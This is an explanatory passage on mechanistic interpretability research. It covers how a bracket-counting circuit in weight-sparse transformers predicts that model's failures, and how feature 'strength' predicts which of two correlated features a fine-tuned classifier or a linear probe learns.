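A researcher can find out which rule a bracket classifier follows by running it on strings that have equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but aren't properly nested. Predicting the rule from attention is useful only when the decisive inputs are unknown or unavailable, and then the researcher must trust a correlation found in other models. The correlation also doesn't show how to change a model, since removing the attention patterns that predict nesting could make the model follow the nesting rule more.

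### Predicting failures from a bracket-counting circuit

Researchers who understand the mechanism inside a single model can predict its failures without comparing it with other models. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained transformers on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. For each of 20 simple tasks, they searched for the smallest circuit (the set of components and connections that performs the task) by replacing everything else with its average activation. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same overall loss.

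In one task, the model had to end a flat list with one closing bracket and a nested list with two. Gao and colleagues traced the circuit through three steps:

1. The embedding of an opening bracket activates a few channels (single dimensions of the residual stream) that serve as bracket detectors.
2. A head with almost uniform attention averages the detectors' signal over all the tokens so far and writes the result to another channel.
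3. A later head compares this average with a threshold. If the average is high enough, the head makes the model output two closing brackets.

The signal for depth is therefore roughly

$$\text{depth signal}\approx k\,\frac{n_{\text{open}}}{n}$$

where $n_{\text{open}}$ is the number of opening brackets so far, $n$ is the number of tokens and $k$ is a constant. The circuit measures how common opening brackets are, which is only a stand-in for how deeply the list is nested.

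Suppose that *k* = 1 and the threshold is 0.15. A nested list with two opening brackets in 10 tokens gives a signal of 0.2, and the model correctly closes both. If the list grows to 20 tokens, the signal falls to 0.1 and the model closes only one. A flat list with one opening bracket in 10 tokens also gives 0.1, and the model correctly closes one. But adding a two-token comment in front that contains an unmatched opening bracket raises the signal to 2/12, or about 0.17, and the model closes one bracket too many.

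Gao and colleagues confirmed both kinds of failure. An unmatched bracket in a code comment made the model treat a flat list as nested, and long nested lists made it output a single closing bracket. The full model also made the errors on long lists, before the researchers removed anything. Those errors closely followed the strength of the depth signal. The counting head's attention is almost uniform, so its attention map alone would have given little reason to expect either failure.

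Long lists also caused errors in ordinary dense models of similar ability. This makes the finding more widely relevant but weaker evidence for the details of the circuit, because any model that averages over the context could fail in this way, whichever channels it uses. The three-step description also leaves out 11 attention channels and 48 MLP neurons that play some part in the task.

Gao and colleagues acknowledge that replacing components with their averages is an imperfect test of whether a circuit matches the model's computation. In February 2026, *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* replicated their main results and presented evidence that the circuits do not reflect what the models compute. The correct predictions about long lists support the idea that the model averages a bracket signal, but they don't establish whether the method generally finds circuits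 that match the model's computation.

### When one feature is stronger than another

The bracket study compares two fixed rules. Other researchers have tested many pairs of features to see whether they could predict which feature a classifier would learn when both fit the data. For one pair, they fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B, a pretrained language model with 1.7 billion parameters, to distinguish Spanish passages containing code from English prose. They then tested it on Spanish prose and on English passages containing code. The model had learned to classify by language.

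The researchers repeated this with 37 features, including sentence length and complexity, emotional tone, capital letters and lying. This gave 663 usable pairs, and they trained on both possible pairings of the features' values. For features *A* and *B*, they averaged the log-odds in favour of *A*'s label over the two kinds of test passage where the features disagree. They found that a single number per feature, its strength, approximately predicts this average:

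$$D_{AB}\approx S_A-S_B$$

The idea resembles chess ratings, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts the result of a game. The researchers estimated the strengths with one pair left out, then predicted which feature would win in that pair. They were right 92.4% of the time. For linear probes trained on the original model's activations, averaged over each passage, the figure was 96.5%.

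For probes, strength depends mostly on how far a feature moves the activations. Suppose each passage's activation is a constant plus $\pm u_A$ and $\pm u_B$, with one sign for each value of each feature. In the training data, the signs always agree, so the two classes differ along $u_A+u_B$, and a strongly regularised probe uses roughly that direction. On a test passage with $+u_A$ and $-u_B$, its score relative to the constant is

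$$(u_A-u_B)\cdot(u_A+u_B)=\lVert u_A\rVert^2-\lVert u_B\rVert^2$$

The probe's predictions therefore follow whichever feature has the longer vector. This fits Hermann and Lampinen's finding that models favour the feature that was easier to decode before training.

The results of fine-tuning were harder to predict from the activations, and the ranking of features differed considerably from the ranking for probes. A probe trained on ambiguous data therefore may not rely on the same feature as a model trained on the same data. Naming the intended feature in the prompt usually shifted the fine-tuned model towards it but hardly affected the probes.

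Strength does not fully explain which feature a model uses. For some pairs, changing which values of the two features went together in the training data reversed the result. A model trained on confident happy passages and hesitant sad ones classified by mood, while one trained on confident sad passages and hesitant happy ones classified by confidence. For pairs of nearly equal strength, training again on the same data sometimes changed which feature the model used, much as chance affected the bracket models. About 40% of fine-tuning runs on such pairs learned neither feature and gave almost every passage the same label.

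These results need more checking than most because AI tools wrote much of the code and the main author did not review it in detail. The author thinks at least one conclusion is more likely than not to be wrong, but gives the overall account about an 80% chance of being correct. The experiments also fine-tuned a pretrained model, whose existing representations could favour some features, whereas a small transformer trained from scratch starts with no learned representations.

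The researchers also tried to make the data less ambiguous by adding one of the two missing kinds of passage, labelled according to the weaker feature. In the first example, this could mean adding English passages with code, so that language no longer predicts every label. The classifier then labelled the other missing kind by the weaker feature in 69% of pairs. It usually failed when the other feature was much stronger, even though the added passages were direct evidence against using that feature alone.
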